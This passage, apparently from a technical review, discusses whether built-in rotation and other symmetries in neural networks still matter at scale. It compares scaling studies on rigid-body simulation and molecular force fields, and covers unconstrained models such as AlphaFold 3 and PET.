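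When both networks had first trained on ImageNet, the ordinary one was ahead by 2.8 points. Pre-training had replaced whatever the built-in symmetry supplied.

### Equal compute, different architectures

If plentiful data can replace a built-in symmetry, networks with and without the symmetry may still differ in how well they use computing time. *Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) studied this with simulated collisions in which three to ten rigid objects fall and hit one another. The network receives the objects' shapes and their positions at two moments, and predicts their positions at the next. Rotating, shifting or reflecting the whole scene, including the direction of gravity, transforms the correct prediction in the same way.

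One study compared an ordinary transformer with an equivariant one of similar design. Its data experiment gave every network the same computing budget and varied the number of distinct training examples by a factor of 100,000. Without augmentation, the equivariant transformer had lower error at every training-set size, by the widest margin on small sets. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary transformer made thousands of passes over a small training set, because it received a newly transformed copy of each example on every pass. When there was enough data to train in a single pass, augmentation made no difference, and the equivariant transformer still had lower error.

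With practically unlimited data, the equivariant transformer's squared error was about half the ordinary transformer's at every compute budget from 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. According to the fitted curves, the ratio of ordinary to equivariant error falls slowly, from 2.3 at the smallest budget to 1.8 at the largest, but the two slopes are uncertain enough that it may not be falling at all.

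The ordinary transformer's squared error falls like C^(−0.268), where C is the number of operations, so it needs about 13 times as many operations to halve that error. But these counts are theoretical. Brehmer and colleagues report that two models with the same count could differ by as much as a factor of ten in training time, because the equivariant transformer uses many small operations that graphics processors handle inefficiently. Their result therefore shows an advantage per operation, most of which could disappear in training time until someone writes faster code.

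### Steeper curves for force fields

A force field predicts the energy of a group of atoms and the force on each atom. Under rotation, the energy is invariant and the forces are equivariant. The labels come from slow quantum-mechanical calculations, so needing fewer of them saves computing time.

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, trained four types of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, using each structure once. All four types repeatedly pass information between neighbouring atoms. When data is the limiting factor, the error falls like D^(−β), where D is the amount of data, so a larger β means a steeper fall. The other exponents describe how the error falls with the number of weights and with the number of operations.

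| Network | Geometric features | Exponent for data | Exponent for weights | Exponent for compute | Extra data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Plain coordinates, no rotation symmetry | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 9.4 times |
| EGNN | Vectors that rotate with the molecule | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 5.9 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 4 times |
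| eSEN | Vectors and higher-order tensors | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.40 | 2.5 times |

The differences are even larger for compute. Halving the error takes about 130 times as many operations with the unconstrained network and fewer than six times as many with eSEN. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found the same ranking when they measured training time in hours, so inefficient code does not explain the ranking. They conclude that symmetry matters more as models grow, and that designers should not rely on the network to discover it.

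The exponents are good evidence that architecture matters at scale, but weaker evidence about symmetry. Only the change from the unconstrained network to EGNN adds rotation symmetry, and it raises the data exponent from 0.31 to 0.39. The larger increases are between networks that all have rotation symmetry but differ in how much geometric detail they can represent. Within eSEN, allowing higher-order tensors raised the compute exponent without changing the symmetry.

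The theory of smooth functions also predicts a much smaller effect than the networks show. The molecules have about 27 atoms on average, so describing one takes 78 coordinates once its position is fixed. Rotation invariance removes three of these. In the formula for kernel regression on a quotient space, this raises the exponent by at most 4%. In the trained networks, moving to EGNN raised the exponent by about 26%, and eSEN's exponent is more than twice the unconstrained network's. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh make the same point about dimensions and call for a theory to explain their exponents.

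The same study also tested two less computationally demanding ways of using the symmetry. One adds the prediction error on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule to the training objective as a symmetry penalty, which makes it a form of augmentation. This slightly improved the exponent for data, worsened the exponent for weights and left the exponent for compute unchanged. Because the copies multiply the computation by six, the error at a given compute budget was about 29% higher.

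The other test trained on 1% of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the unconstrained network began to overfit, and its error stopped following the curve from the single-pass experiment. Augmentation with random rotations restored that curve, with the same exponent of about 0.14. Augmentation therefore worked as well as fresh molecules would have, but the network's curve was still less steep than eSEN's, and the gap between the two kept growing with compute. Averaging the unconstrained network's predictions over several rotations lowered its error by a constant factor and also left the exponent unchanged.

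### Successful models without built-in rotation symmetry

Some of the best-known models for molecules have no built-in symmetry under rotations and shifts of the whole molecule. One is AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version of Google DeepMind's system for predicting the structures of proteins and other molecules. Lippmann and Hamprecht (2026), in *Rotational Equivariance in Machine Learning*, quote its developers' explanation that they found such symmetry unnecessary and left it out to simplify the architecture, which they trained with augmentation instead. AlphaFold 3 shows that a model can be very accurate without the constraint, but it doesn't show how many examples the constraint would have saved.

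In *Pushing the limits of unconstrained machine-learned interatomic potentials*, Bigi, Pegolo and colleagues (2026) report similar success with force fields. Their network, PET, has no built-in rotation symmetry, yet on large datasets it was as accurate as the leading equivariant networks and made predictions quickly. It often needed more passes through the data, because it had to learn the symmetry as well as the physics. Dropping rotation symmetry is only one source of the speed. Some models also predict forces directly instead of deriving them from the energy, which makes them two to three times faster, but their simulations may not conserve energy.

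PET still builds in other symmetries. Bigi and colleagues estimate how many transformed copies of an atom's surroundings a network would need to learn each symmetry by augmentation, if it has to resolve movements of 0.1 ångström (an ångström is about the size of an atom). Reordering 30 neighbouring atoms would take 30! copies, which is impossible. Shifts within a repeating cell 10 ångströms wide would take about a million, and reflection through a point would take only two. They estimate about 20,000 for rotations and consider this attainable, especially since large datasets already contain similar arrangements of atoms in many orientations.

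The figure for rotations is probably too low. It counts the directions in which one atom can lie, at a distance of 4 ångströms, but leaves out the turn about that direction. Dividing this turn into about 250 steps of 0.1 ångström raises the count to five million copies, more than for the shifts the paper rules out. PET still learns to handle rotations well enough to be accurate, so the number of distinguishable copies is evidently a poor guide to how hard a symmetry is to learn.

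The number of weights is not a reliable measure of the saving either. *Efficient Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) explains that a linear model needs more coefficients without rotation symmetry than with it, but that this comparison does not apply to neural networks. Orb-v3, a force field without built-in rotation symmetry, has fewer parameters than several equivariant models on the same public leaderboard.

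### Accurate but not exactly symmetric

A model can make good predictions without being exactly symmetric. *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials* (2026) scores force fields on how precisely their predictions respect rotations. Models with built-in equivariance scored above 0.98, and most scored 1.000. PET, Orb and AllScaip, which have to learn the symmetry, scored close to zero. The score is strict and does not measure the accuracy of the energies, so a model can score poorly and still be useful.

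More data and larger networks may not remove the remaining error. In simulated motion, Wang gave an ordinary network 313 times as many weights and 16 times as much data, and its equivariance error was still about a million times that of an equivariant network, whose error came only from rounding. The ordinary network had trained on only part of the range of orientations, but training on the full range did not make it exactly equivariant either.

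Users can often correct such errors afterwards. Bigi and colleagues recommend averaging predictions over a grid of rotations, or rotating the whole system at random before each time step in a simulation of moving atoms, which adds almost no computation. Without a correction, a crystal that should be symmetric can settle into a slightly distorted shape, and software that looks for exact symmetry may misclassify it.

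### Does scale make built-in symmetry unnecessary?

People who oppose building in symmetry often cite "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued that building human knowledge into a system helps in the short run, but that general methods do better in the long run because they make better use of growing computing power. Equivariant networks also take more effort to program and tune, and their specialised operations run less efficiently on standard hardware. AlphaFold 3, PET and the reversal that Hölzl and colleagues saw after pre-training all fit this view.

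Defenders of built-in symmetry reply that an ordinary network uses data and computation to learn a symmetry its designers already knew. The results of Brehmer and colleagues support them when networks are compared at equal numbers of operations, and those of Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also support them at equal hours of computation. Defenders can also point out that the supposedly general methods contain symmetries too. Transformers treat their inputs as an unordered set unless position information is added, and both transformers that Brehmer and colleagues compared were equivariant to reordering. Hardly anyone proposes to learn that symmetry from data, so in practice the dispute is mostly about rotations.

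Lippmann and Hamprecht reject both blanket rules and describe the evidence as conflicting. Some equivariant networks give each atom its own coordinate frame, based on the positions of its neighbours. They report that these networks gained accuracy faster with more data than augmented networks did, but that the augmented networks could be more accurate on small training sets. This runs against the usual expectation that symmetry helps most when data are scarce.

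Part of the apparent disagreement between the two scaling studies comes from how they measure error. Brehmer and colleagues use squared error, while Ngo and Ravanbakhsh use absolute error. Taking square roots changes the ordinary transformer's compute exponent from 0.268 to 0.134, close to the unconstrained force field's 0.14, and reduces the factor of two between the transformers' errors to about 1.4. At 10¹⁷ operations, the fitted force-field curves also give the unconstrained network 1.4 times the error of EGNN, the simplest equivariant network. The studies differ sharply only over networks with richer geometric features, where eSEN's error is lower by a factor of more than four.

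The choice of unconstrained network also matters. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh left out plain transformers because training became unstable as the models grew, and the network they used instead got worse when they added layers. PET, by contrast, uses transformer layers within each atom's neighbourhood. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also did not study pre-training a network to remove noise from molecular structures, as Orb does, and their largest models had to fit on a single graphics processor. The unconstrained models that compete with equivariant ones in practice may therefore follow a better curve than the one Ngo and Ravanbakhsh measured.

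Training length explains much of the rest. On a small dataset, an unconstrained network can catch up if it goes through the data many times with new rotations each time, as the transformers did over thousands of passes. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh used one pass in their main experiment and 100 in their small-data one. Augmentation may therefore be sufficient for someone who has few labels but can train for a long time, though it may be wasteful on a fixed computing budget.

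Equivariant networks may also gain from a symmetry that rotating whole examples does not capture. As Lippmann and Hamprecht explain, most of them recognise a small group of atoms in any orientation, even if the rest of the molecule does not rotate with it. Two identical fragments that point in different directions then count as two examples of the same pattern. Augmentation rotates both fragments together, so a network trained that way still has to learn that they are alike. This sharing resembles a convolution's use of one filter at every position. It could help explain why equivariance helped with upright photographs of aircraft, and why the force-field exponents improved by more than removing three dimensions would suggest.
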